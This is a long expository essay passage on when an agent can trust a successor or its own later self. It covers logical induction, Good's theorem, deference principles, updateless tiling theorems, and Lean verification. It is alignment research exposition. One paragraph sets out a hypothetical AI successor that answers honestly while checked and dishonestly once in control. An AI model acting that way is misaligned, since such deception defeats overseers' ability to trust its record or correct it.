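1. Eₙ(φₙ · C) ≈ Eₙ(q · C). Even when the inductor counts only the cases that C picks out, its present expectation for φₙ matches its expectation of its later probability.
2. Whenever C is above 0, q is above pₙ. This is how we defined C.
3. So Eₙ(q · C) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(C), and the theorem follows from line 1.

**A sentence the inductor will later hold above 95 per cent likely.** The inductor can give a sentence a low probability now and still trust a high probability it assigns later. Let φ be "lighting the lamp is safe". Suppose that today the inductor gives φ a probability of 30 per cent, and gives a 20 per cent chance that q will be clearly above 0.95. For simplicity, suppose that otherwise q will be below 0.95. Then Eₙ(C) is 0.2, and by the theorem Eₙ(φ · C) is at least about 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. So in the cases where the inductor will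 become confident, φ is true at least about 95 per cent of the time. In the other cases it is true at most about 14 per cent of the time, because the overall probability is 30 per cent.

This reading is only rough. If the shortfall on that day is 0.01, the 0.19 could fall to 0.18, and the 95 per cent to 90. If the chance of later confidence is only 1 per cent, the same shortfall removes the guarantee. The theorem therefore provides little assurance about conclusions that the inductor hardly expects to reach.

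Let φ be the sentence "the inductor will give φ a probability below 50 per cent on day f(n)", and let q be the probability it gives φ on that day. If the inductor learns that q will be at least 50 per cent, then φ is false and its probability should be 0. So an exact rule that φ is at least 50 per cent likely whenever q is at least 50 per cent would be wrong.

With the blurred threshold and pₙ set to 0.5, φ is false whenever C is above 0, because q is then above 0.5. So φ · C is always 0, and the theorem requires Eₙ(C) to shrink to zero as well. The inductor therefore comes to expect that its later probability q will not be clearly above 0.5, which is correct because q will be extremely close to 0.5. If it supposes only that q will be very near 0.5, it gives φ a probability of about 0.5. The inductor can thus trust its later beliefs in general and still make an exception for the one kind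 of sentence about which it knows something those beliefs cannot reflect.

Sentences like this can arise whenever somebody reacts to a forecast. For example, if a saboteur plans to destroy the beacon as soon as B becomes confident that it is safe, "the beacon is safe" is such a sentence.

### Could A hand over control on this basis?

Suppose A and B run the same inductor with the same source of theorems, but B's computer is faster, so B has reached day f(n) when A is still on day n. The theorem covers what the program calculates for day f(n), whichever computer runs it. If A knows that B is running the program correctly, A can therefore trust B's present beliefs as it trusts its own later ones. This is the argument that B reaches the same conclusions as A but sooner, with probabilities in place of proofs. B can use the same argument to trust an even faster successor, and no theory has to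 get weaker with each successor.

But A has to decide on a particular day, and the theorem is only about the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing an inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. One could set every price to zero on day 23, and the criterion would still hold. So none of the theorems gives A a guarantee if it hands over the beacon on that day.

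A also cannot, in general, calculate how long to wait. No computable function gives, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. If one existed, a program could use it to decide whether any given sentence φ is provable. The program would search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a day after the one the function gives on which the price is still too low. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, the price settles below $1 and the second search succeeds. No program can decide provability for a theory such as Peano arithmetic, so no such function exists.

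An agent that takes every action it considers 95 per cent safe can expect about one disaster in twenty actions, whereas Fallenstein wanted the risk of each rewrite to be below one in 100 billion. The theorem allows a correspondingly high pₙ, but nothing guarantees that the shortfall will be that small by the handover. An inductor also supplies only probabilities, so the designers would need a separate method for choosing actions.

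The algorithm is far too slow to run in practice, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. For each set of prices it tries, it must consider the possible combinations of true and false for the sentences being traded. A hundred sentences have more than 10³⁰ combinations, and the algorithm may try a huge number of sets of prices before finding a suitable one.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their theorems in ordinary written mathematics. A version for a proof assistant needs a definition of polynomial time that counts a program's steps, because the written proofs often show that a trader is efficient by remarking that one can write down its rule quickly. The self-trust theorem holds for every market that satisfies the criterion, so its machine-checked proof could take the criterion as a premise and leave out the algorithm. A separate proof, using Brouwer's theorem, would then have to show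 that such a market exists, since otherwise the self-trust theorem might be true only because no market satisfies the criterion.

### When should one inductor trust another?

In most cases of interest, B isn't a faster copy of A. On the MATS page, Demski asks when one reasoner with limited time should come to trust another, and proposes to study this with two logical inductors. One represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other the progress of AI. He has prioritized this over his earlier work on updateless decision theory because he wants a model closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories.

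A natural condition for a human inductor H to trust an AI inductor M is that the self-trust inequality holds with H's expectations on both sides and M's probability in place of q. Under this condition, if H supposes that M is more than 95 per cent confident of φ, H should give φ a probability of at least about 95 per cent.

The criterion seems to give part of an answer. Suppose that M's probabilities reach H's market in time for traders to use them, and that proofs later settle the sentences. A trader could then buy when M's probability was above H's price and sell when it was below. If M were reliably better informed, this trader would make unlimited profits, so H's prices would have to move towards M's. H would come to trust M on those subjects without understanding how M worked.

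This argument works only for sentences that T proves or refutes. If T does neither for φ, both inductors' probabilities for φ converge to limits strictly between 0 and 1, and the criterion doesn't require those limits to be equal. T may be unable to settle some of the questions that matter most to people, such as whether a successor wants what they want.

It also matters whether M has a reason to change its behaviour. If M answered honestly whenever H could check, and dishonestly once it was in control, it would have a perfect record up to the handover. The guarantees for H would still hold. H would lose money on M's later claims and learn to discount them, but by then the beacon might be gone. To help here, a theorem would need a premise about how M works or what it is trying to do, in addition to its record.

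### Estimates that come with arguments

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. Its price for φ may come from a huge mixture of traders, and A could not ask B for the reasons behind it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center propose a different kind of reasoner, called a heuristic estimator. It is an efficient program that takes a statement and a set of arguments about it and returns a probability, which new arguments can change.

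The arguments treat two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N, and therefore infinitely many overall. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime. We drop that prediction once someone points out that one of the two numbers is always even.

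An estimator of this kind might be able to trust itself without running into Löb's obstacle, for much the same reason as Armstrong's probabilistic reasoner. Its conclusions are estimates it can revise, so relying on them does not turn "I would estimate that φ is likely" into a proof of φ. A could then treat B's estimate as its own best guess, and B could pass on the arguments to A to examine.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, and know of no estimator that has them all. They also do not expect each valid argument to bring an estimate closer to the truth, and their example of twin primes shows why. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime and doubles the estimate. But the best current estimate, which includes further corrections, is only about 1.3 times the original. Someone who knew only the first correction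 would be further from that figure than someone who knew none. So A cannot conclude that B's estimate is better just because B has considered all of A's arguments and others too.

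## Trusting a choice before knowing what it will be

A theorem in decision theory comes close to proving the argument that B will choose better than A because B knows more and wants the same things. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. A can use this as a reason to hand over the beacon only if it regards B's choice as the one A would make with B's information.

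### Free information and better decisions

Suppose A can keep the beacon's old lamp, which is worth 40, or install a new lamp, which is worth 100 if its wiring is sound and nothing if it isn't. A thinks the two cases equally likely, so the new lamp has an expected utility of 50, and A would install it. If A could first test the wiring without losing any utility, it would install the new lamp when the wiring was sound and keep the old one otherwise. Half the time it would get 100 and half the time 40, so deciding after the test has an expected utility of 70.

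Good's proof covers every case of this kind. Let e be a possible result of the test, p(e) its probability, and E(u | a, e) the expected utility of act a after A learns e.

1. Pick any act a. After each result e, the best act available is worth at least E(u | a, e), because a is one of the acts available.
2. Average both sides over the possible results, weighted by p(e). Deciding after the test is then worth at least the average of E(u | a, e).
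3. That average is E(u | a), the expected utility of choosing a now.
4. This holds for every a, including the one that looks best now. So deciding after the test is worth at least as much as deciding now.

Others had the idea before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) mentions an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and identifies another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) also credits L. J. Savage, and extends the theorem to evidence that shifts A's probabilities without making A certain of anything, such as a glimpse of the wiring in poor light.

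### From taking advice to handing over

Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The proof assumes that the test uses up nothing A values and doesn't change what it measures. If a saboteur cuts the wires whenever A starts a test, for example, A is better off not testing. The proof also assumes that A will revise its probabilities correctly based on the result and then choose the best act by its present standards.

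The last two assumptions matter most for a handover, since B will do the revising and choosing. Let B inspect the wiring and be right with probability r, whether the wiring is sound or not. A follows B's verdict blindly. If the wiring is sound, A gets 100 with probability r and 40 otherwise. If it is unsound, A gets 40 with probability r and nothing otherwise. Following B is therefore worth

½(100r + 40(1 − r)) + ½(40r) = 50r + 20

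Trusting B is worth 70 to A when B is always right, but it is worth at least 50, the value of deciding without B, only when r is at least 0.6. If r is 0.5, A would get 45 and would do better to ignore B.

Good's theorem still holds, because it applies to an A that hears the verdict and then decides for itself. Such an A never expects less than 50. If B were right only one time in five, A could do the opposite of what B recommended and expect 60. A gives up the chance to correct for B's mistakes when it hands over control.

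Whether A should hand the choice to B can also depend on the stakes. Suppose r is 0.7 and B acts as if it were certain of its verdict. If the old lamp is worth 40, following B is worth 55, which beats 50. If the old lamp is worth 80, following B is worth 75, so A should keep the old lamp. If B knew it was only 70 per cent reliable, it would keep the old lamp too, because it would value the new one at 70 at most. For A to hand over decisions of every kind, B's confidence has to match its reliability.

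### Experts who are unsure of themselves

The best-known formal version of this requirement is the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 for a person's own future opinions. Philosophers have since applied principles of the same form to other experts. Let π be A's probabilities and P the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. The principle is

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ

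so on the supposition that the expert's probabilities are ρ, A should adopt ρ. If A obeys this principle with respect to B, Good's proof applies to the handover, with B's possible opinions in place of the possible test results.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that the reflection principle is too strong for "modest" experts, who are uncertain what their own opinions are. Suppose that when the wiring is sound, B is 90 per cent confident that it is sound, and when it is unsound, B is 80 per cent confident that it is unsound. If A learned that B was 90 per cent confident that the wiring was sound, A would know that it was, since B has that opinion only when it is sound. A's probability would then be 100 per cent, not the 90 that the principle requires. A should still let B decide, because B would install the new lamp when the wiring was sound and keep the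 old one when it wasn't. The handover is therefore worth the full 70.

A popular repair is too weak. It has A adopt the opinions B would have if B also learned what its own opinions were. Suppose B is 80 per cent confident that the wiring is unsound when it is sound, and 80 per cent confident that it is sound when it is unsound. If B learned its own opinion, it could work out the truth, so A can satisfy the repaired principle. But B hasn't learned its own opinion, so it would keep the old lamp when the wiring is sound and install the new one when it is unsound. The handover would be worth 20.

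Dorst and colleagues propose instead that A defers to B when, for every possible decision, A expects to do at least as well by letting B decide. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_π(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

In words, if A supposes that B's estimate of X is at least t, then A's own estimate is also at least t. One half of the proof is short. If the condition fails for some X, and B has to choose between X and a fixed sum just below t, B will take X whenever its estimate is at least t. In those cases A expects X to be worth less than the fixed sum, so A would rather decide for itself.

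When X is the truth of a single sentence φ, the condition becomes "if B is at least 95 per cent confident of φ, then φ is at least 95 per cent likely", and likewise for any other threshold. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has this form, except that its threshold is blurred. The condition for sentences does not by itself justify a handover. In a counterexample by Dorst and colleagues, A gives three possibilities probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent, and a bet pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. A trusts B about every sentence, even on the supposition that some other sentence is true. B would take the bet under any of the three sets of opinions it might have, expecting to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, but A expects the bet to lose 0.26.

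Total Trust is demanding because it covers every decision. As Dorst and colleagues point out, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. A would need to trust B only on questions that affect the beacon, though if B is a capable successor, those may include most questions.

### Policies that rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues start from a different definition of trust: A trusts B if A would not prefer to modify B when given the opportunity. Whether A trusts B therefore depends on which modifications are possible. A person could trust an AI system in this sense, and an AI that trusted people this way would not want to interfere with their decisions. The paper's theorems are about a single agent at different moments, so they concern whether the agent would want to change now what it will do later.

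They describe an agent by its policy, which gives an action for every observation the agent might make, with memories counted as part of the observation. Some actions modify the policy. Suppose agent A rewires itself each morning so that it will light a lamp in the evening, although its unmodified rule for the evening is to leave the lamp dark. To an outside observer, A looks the same as an agent that makes the same movements in the morning without changing its policy, and lights the lamp in the evening because its policy already said to.

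The second description is the effective policy, eff(π), which behaves outwardly like the policy π but never modifies itself. Constructing it means replacing each self-modifying action with a harmless action that looks identical, and replacing the responses it would have changed with the ones it would have installed, until no self-modifying action is left. Demski and colleagues have to assume that this process always ends and has only one possible result. This excludes endless loops of modification, and modifications to the same response where the result depends on which happens first.

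### Choosing as one would have committed to choose

The agents in the theorems follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent chooses the response to its present observation that it would have wanted to commit to in advance, without first revising its probabilities.

In the usual example, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, while refusing is worth nothing. An updating agent would therefore like to bind its later self to pay, so it does not trust that self. Good's theorem fails here because the payment after tails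 depends on what the agent would do after learning that the coin landed heads. An updateless agent pays and has no need to bind itself.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, picks one response at a time. For an observation o it chooses

π(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | π(o) = a)

where E uses the agent's original probabilities. Dai found that this can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red in the other round, red is worth $4 and green only $2. It may press red both times, although it knows that green both times would be better.

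UDT 1.1 corrects this by choosing the whole policy at once:

π = the policy with the highest E(u | the agent's policy is π)

It compares all four combinations of buttons and picks green twice.

### A proof with nobody to trust

The first theorem of Demski and colleagues is about UDT 1.1 and assumes that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility, a condition called Policy Fairness. Without some assumption like this, no such theorem could hold, because agents might get less utility just for not modifying themselves.

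Theorem 1 states that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. For any self-modifying policy π, the policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy. π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. Since eff(π) is as good as π, no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than all the others.

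Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because UDT 1.1 settles every response in one calculation, so no earlier decision has to rely on a later one. A real agent cannot plan for every observation in advance and has to do new thinking later. Under the Vingean principle, A should be able to trust that thinking without knowing what it will produce.

UDT 1.0 chooses at each observation separately. Theorem 2 covers it only under the assumption that whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when considered separately. The agent's trust in itself therefore follows from an assumption that its choices are good, not from how it makes them.

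### The third theorem

Theorem 3 comes closer to what A needs. Suppose A has observed o and is considering a self-modifying action m, which would change A's response to an observation o′. Let m̂ be the harmless action that looks like m. Below, a denotes an action at o that does not modify A.

Write V(a) for the utility A expects if it responds to o with a, and V(a, b) for the utility it expects if it also responds to o′ with b. Two further letters stand for descriptions of a response to o′:

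- J is the response to o′ that belongs to the best pair, so it is the b for which the maximum of V(a, b) over a is highest.
- K is the response to o′ that has the highest expected utility when A considers it separately, as UDT 1.0 does.

A may be sure that it will do K without knowing which action K is, just as one can be sure that the tallest person in a room is in the room without knowing who it is. The theorem has five assumptions:

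- Limited Self-Modification: m changes A's response to o′ and to nothing else, and the response it installs, bₘ, does not modify A any further.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: V(m) = V(m̂, bₘ). Forcing a later response is worth the same as pretending to force it and then giving that response anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: maxₐ V(a, J) ≥ max over a and b of V(a, b). If A supposes only that its later response will be the one from the best pair, it expects at least as much as if it could name the best pair.
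- Action Coordination: P(J = K) = 1. A is certain that the later response that looks best separately also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: P(π(o′) = K) = 1. A is certain that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0.

The proof is a chain in which each expression is at most as large as the next.

1. V(m) = V(m̂, bₘ), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(m̂, bₘ) ≤ maxₐ V(a, bₘ), because m̂ is one of the actions that a can stand for.
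3. maxₐ V(a, bₘ) ≤ max over a and b of V(a, b), because bₘ is one of the possible responses.
4. The maximum over pairs ≤ maxₐ V(a, J), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. maxₐ V(a, J) = maxₐ V(a, K), by Action Coordination.
6. maxₐ V(a, K) = maxₐ V(a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. Supposing that A will do K adds nothing, since A was already certain of it.

So V(m) is at most maxₐ V(a), which means some ordinary action is at least as good as modifying the later response. The proof doesn't specify what that response will be. As Demski and colleagues say, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure and concludes that it can leave its later choices alone.

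The button example shows why the theorem needs Action Coordination. Suppose that in the first round the agent could press green and also force itself to press green in the second, which would be worth $10. If the agent has an 80 per cent chance of pressing red later, its best ordinary action is to press red, which is worth only $4, so it would correctly choose to modify itself.

### How good will the choice be?

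Most of the difficulty is in line 4. In one example, A cleans the lens in the morning, and in the evening it will either light the lamp or leave it dark. A values lighting the lamp at 10 and leaving it dark at 6 on average. It could rewire itself now to light the lamp. It could also leave the decision until the evening, but it has not worked out what its procedure will recommend and gives "leave it dark" a 30 per cent chance.

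If A still values darkness at 6 in those cases, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 from its evening self. That is less than 10, so it rewires itself. A more trusting A would reason that if its procedure recommends darkness, there is probably a good reason, perhaps a storm that makes the lamp dangerous. If darkness is worth 12 in those cases, A expects 10.6 and does not rewire itself. Faith in Joint Argmax requires A to reason in this more trusting way.

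In both the assumption and Good's inequality, a choice that A cannot yet name is worth at least as much as the best choice it can name now. Good proves his inequality by assuming that A will learn something, revise its probabilities accordingly, and then choose the best act. In Theorem 3, the evening response depends on A's original probabilities, and A is unsure of the response only because it has not calculated it. Good's proof does not apply to this kind of ignorance, so Demski and colleagues have to assume the inequality.

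A reasoner that already knew the results of all calculations would satisfy the assumption trivially, because it would know which response J was. But since it would also know its own procedure, it would know what it was about to do at o. Every other action would have probability zero, and V(a) would be undefined for those actions, because ordinary probability theory does not define expectations conditional on events with probability zero. The theorem is therefore most useful for agents that are uncertain about their own calculations, which ordinary probability theory doesn't describe.

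Demski and colleagues call the assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. An observer could be confident that Deep Blue would win without knowing its moves, but the assumption requires more than that, because the proof fails if A underestimates at all how good its later choice will be.

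The assumptions allow A to overestimate its evening self. Apart from the limit on self-modification, they concern what A expects, not how well its choices turn out. If A greatly overrated its evening self, it would satisfy Faith in Joint Argmax and leave that self alone, however badly that self performed. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent won't want to change, but showing that the agent is good enough to keep requires a separate argument.

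They also criticize their result for severely limiting self-modification, since a real change to a program would alter many responses at once. They expect that the proof could allow more, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change. A further criticism is that the proof relies on the agent's expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's self-referential probabilities, described in the previous section, could make these expectations consistent, but no program can compute those probabilities.

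### An agent that has not finished thinking

Demski and colleagues plan to start from logical induction to get a more realistic theorem. The first difficulty is that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An updateless agent does what it would have committed to at the start, so if it relied on those early beliefs, its commitments would be close to arbitrary.

Demski and colleagues look for a solution in a variant of the game with Omega. The coin is now biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. If Omega, after tails, asks what the agent would have done having seen those same practice tosses, the best policy is to use them. The agent should pay when it puts the probability of heads below 10/11. Above that, the expected loss from paying $10 exceeds the expected gain from receiving $100. If Omega instead averages over all the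 practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and always pay. So an updateless agent uses evidence unless it has a reason not to. They want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, which would stop poor early beliefs from doing much harm. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, describes the related aim of letting some probabilities change without updating fully on the evidence.

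It is also unclear what such an agent observes. Its beliefs change as it thinks, even when nothing new happens in the world, so its policy has to depend on its whole state of belief. But on any day an inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced.

Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction adds rules for these very long sentences. Today's price for φ must equal the average of the prices φ might have tomorrow, weighted by today's probability for each full list of tomorrow's prices. Moving from one day's prices to the next then amounts to learning which list is correct. Good's proof needs this kind of learning, so the rules might eventually provide a way to prove something like Faith in Joint Argmax instead of assuming it. They are still incomplete, because an inductor could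 satisfy them while its prices for long sentences give zero probability to any change in its prices, even though its prices do change.

Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions. The agent's estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and if the agent believes a statement holds for every x, it should believe the statement for each particular x, even when the sentences involved are very long. They conjecture that some version of these conditions is enough for UDT 1.0 to work. Demski and Martín Soto had already tried to build an updateless theory on logical induction, but that work did not lead to a tiling theorem.

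Eisenstat had earlier proved a tiling theorem for agents that use logical inductors. In the long run, such an agent prefers its own future actions to any other efficiently computable sequence of actions. The theorem covers only a fixed number of steps ahead, and it assumes that the inductor's errors shrink at a known rate.

### When any action might go wrong

In the March 2025 paper, an action either modifies the agent or it doesn't, and modifications always work. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops this division. Any action may now disrupt the agent's later computation, and the agent estimates the probability of this. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

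It fits the beacon better. Lighting the lamp might cause a power surge that damages A's computer, and an attempt by A to rewrite its code might fail. If A's evening choice is worth 10 when its computer works and 4 when a surge has scrambled it, a 1 per cent chance of a surge makes the evening worth 9.94 on average, slightly less than it would be without the risk. If A distrusted its evening self and expected only 3 from it, the possible surge would be a reason to light the lamp. An agent that trusts its later choices has no reason to seek out such disruptions.

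In writing notes posted online as abramdemski (2025), Demski traces the other part of the title to Scott Garrabrant, who heard a talk on the earlier theorems and suggested that instances of UDT might communicate. The button example illustrates why this could help. Suppose that after the first round the agent could leave itself an honest note recording which button it pressed. A "green" note exists only if the first press was green, so the best response to it is green, however unlikely the agent thought such a note was, and by the same reasoning the best response to a "red" note is red. In the first round, the agent can therefore expect $10 from green and $5 from red, so it presses green. With the note, the agent can coordinate across rounds without choosing its whole policy at once.

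According to the same notes, Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he discarded several drafts while working out the details with Anthropic's model Claude 4. This history is a good reason to want a machine-checked version, which the next section discusses.

### Learning to have faith

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up online by June 2026, weakens the assumption that Demski and colleagues found hardest to defend. Suppose A underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε. Line 4 of the proof then holds with ε added on the right. The other lines do not increase this error, so A prefers modifying itself to its best ordinary action by at most ε. In the lamp example, A expected 8.8 instead of 10 and preferred rewiring by 1.2, exactly the amount of its underestimate.

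In the follow-up, the agent learns by testing hypotheses. Each hypothesis includes a recommended pair of responses and a predicted reward, which the agent checks against what happens. Over time, its average shortfall from the best pair goes to zero. The proof treats mistakes about Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure in a similar way. Under further conditions, the agent's average preference for modifying itself goes to zero too.

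If an agent strongly preferred to rewrite itself on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and never on other days, its average preference for doing so would still go to zero. But a single rewrite may replace the agent with something the theorem doesn't cover.

One of the further conditions is that A's current choice gives it no evidence about its later choice. The follow-up gives an example of what can happen otherwise. One action is worth 0.9 if the later response is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while another is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better whichever response follows. But if A expects the bad response after the first action and the good response after the second, it values them at 0.2 and 0.8 and picks the worse action.

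A doesn't need this condition if it explores by continuing to try every combination of ordinary responses, though less and less often. That may be reasonable for an agent that chooses between advertisements, but one of A's combinations destroys the beacon, and A would have to try that one too. The proof also assumes that each combination gives the same average reward however often A tries it, which would no longer be true once the beacon was gone.

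These results also require A and its successor to share one set of prices, because the proof uses A's own market to value the successor's choices. If B has its own inductor, there are two sets of prices, and the follow-up leaves this case open. It suggests that A might tell B which comparisons between actions matter and commit B to learning them reliably, rather than try to predict B's actions.

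## Whether the checked theorem says what the informal argument meant

Suppose an engineer announces that Lean has verified that A can safely hand the beacon over to B. Lean's kernel has checked only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Somebody still has to read the definitions and judge whether "safe" in the Lean file means what people who depend on the beacon mean by it, and whether the premises are true of the real A and B.

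### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

The easiest way to prove a worthless theorem about the handover is to assume the difficult part. In Lean, one could take line 5 of the argument from shared rules, "if T proves an action safe, it is safe", as a premise and derive that B takes only safe actions. The theorem would be correct and usable by someone with independent reasons to trust T, but A could not use it because A reasons in T, and T cannot prove the premise.

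Lean's usual check for hidden assumptions would not reveal the problem. The check is a command that lists the axioms a proof depends on, and most projects aim for a clean list, with only Lean's three standard axioms. A premise in the theorem's statement is not an axiom, so it doesn't appear on the list, and a reader has to look at the statement to find it. For example, *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) has a clean list but also some "bridge hypotheses", which it describes as visible assumptions in its theorem statements.

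A definition that nothing satisfies is harder to spot. Suppose a file defines an ideal successor as an agent whose theory is consistent, includes arithmetic, has axioms that a program can list, and proves its own consistency. No such agent exists, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Lean would accept proofs both that every ideal successor protects the beacon and that every ideal successor destroys it, since neither claim has a counterexample.

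The remedy is to construct an example. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) turns the principles of Austrian economics into axioms and has Lean check a model in which they are all true, which shows that they don't contradict each other. An example that fails the definition is useful too. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* depends on one assumption about trust, that an outside statement of a player's intentions is accurate. It gives one case where the assumption holds and one where it doesn't, which shows that the assumption can hold but doesn't always.

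A theorem can also prove less than its name suggests. *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, records 804 results and marks 19 of them as proving less than the result they are named after. For the beacon, a file might define a safe action as one that leaves the beacon standing at the end of the current step, so starting a slow fire would count as safe.

The word "better" in the informal arguments is just as ambiguous. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) covers one sense, discussed below. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates two others, using an agent that repairs small logical programs by changing their operators. Learning from the inputs on which its earlier attempts had failed cut the agent's average number of verifier calls from 1,094 to about 10, but it could still reach only the same 2,187 targets.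 Letting it edit more of each program raised the number of reachable targets from 81 to 2,187. Both changes make the agent better, but a theorem about a B that finds A's answers sooner does not cover a B that finds answers A could never reach.

### Programs that prove things about each other

A 2026 formalisation tests these questions on agents that, like A, act on proofs about other agents. In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing to cooperate or defect. The usual game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

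The first version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs, counting each program paired with a copy of itself. The researchers wrote a proof of the outcome for each pair, and Lean checked the proofs. They also built an AI pipeline that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a Lean theorem about the outcome. It reproved 40 of the 45 theorems by itself. All 45 already had proofs, so the five failures show a limit of the pipeline and cast no doubt on the outcomes. The 40 successes show that the pipeline can find proofs, but Lean's kernel did not check its translations from English.

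Small differences in translation can change the result. The strategy "I cooperate with anyone who cooperates with me" could be written as DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. It could also be written as CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect. When k is large enough, two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, while two copies of CupodBot defect, even though CupodBot sounds more generous.

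When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. Duclaux and colleagues proved this in a later paper, which answers a question from Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any proof in the programs' formal system and exchange "cooperate" and "defect" throughout. The result is still a valid proof, and it has the same length.
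2. The same exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. So when they play each other, they must take opposite actions.
3. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, and the system proves only true sentences. So DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates while the other defects.

The first step works because Duclaux and colleagues designed the system to allow it. If "cooperate" were the number 0 and "defect" the number 1, exchanging them could make a proof invalid or change its length. They therefore left open which number stands for which action and stated the relevant axiom in both orders. Critch and colleagues had asked about a more loosely specified extension of Peano arithmetic, but the proof checked in Lean settles the question for one specific system, as Duclaux and colleagues say.

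Formalisation also exposed a mistake about what a program does. Critch and colleagues describe DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that "my cooperation implies your defection", and state that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large enough k it defects against every opponent.

1. DIMCID looks for a proof of "if not p, then q". In logic, this is the same as "p or q".
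2. If p has a short enough proof, so does "p or q". DIMCID then finds that proof and defects. So if p has a short enough proof, p is true.
3. The system can prove line 2 for all large k at once. By the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, p therefore has a short proof, and DIMCID defects.

In English, "my cooperation implies your defection" suggests that the two choices are connected. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so DIMCID can make the sentence true by defecting, whatever the opponent does. Three specialists described the program correctly in words but misjudged what it would do.

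Readers can check this formalisation without reading all of its roughly 159,000 lines. Duclaux and colleagues identify ten definitions on which every result depends, including the length of a proof, what it means to have a proof of at most k symbols, and how a program runs. A reader can study these definitions and the theorem statements, and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proofs. The definitions build on an existing Lean library for logic, which readers also have to trust.

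### The premises of Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a theorem about two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If the probabilities they now give to an event E are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on. If A and B started with the same beliefs, the theorem would rule out one kind of open disagreement between them.

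To prove this, let C be the smallest event that is common knowledge at the true state. The first person's information divides C into pieces, and in every piece that person gives E the same probability, q₁. The original probability of E given C is a weighted average over these pieces, so it is also q₁. The same argument for the second person shows that this probability is q₂. Both people started with the same probabilities, so q₁ = q₂.

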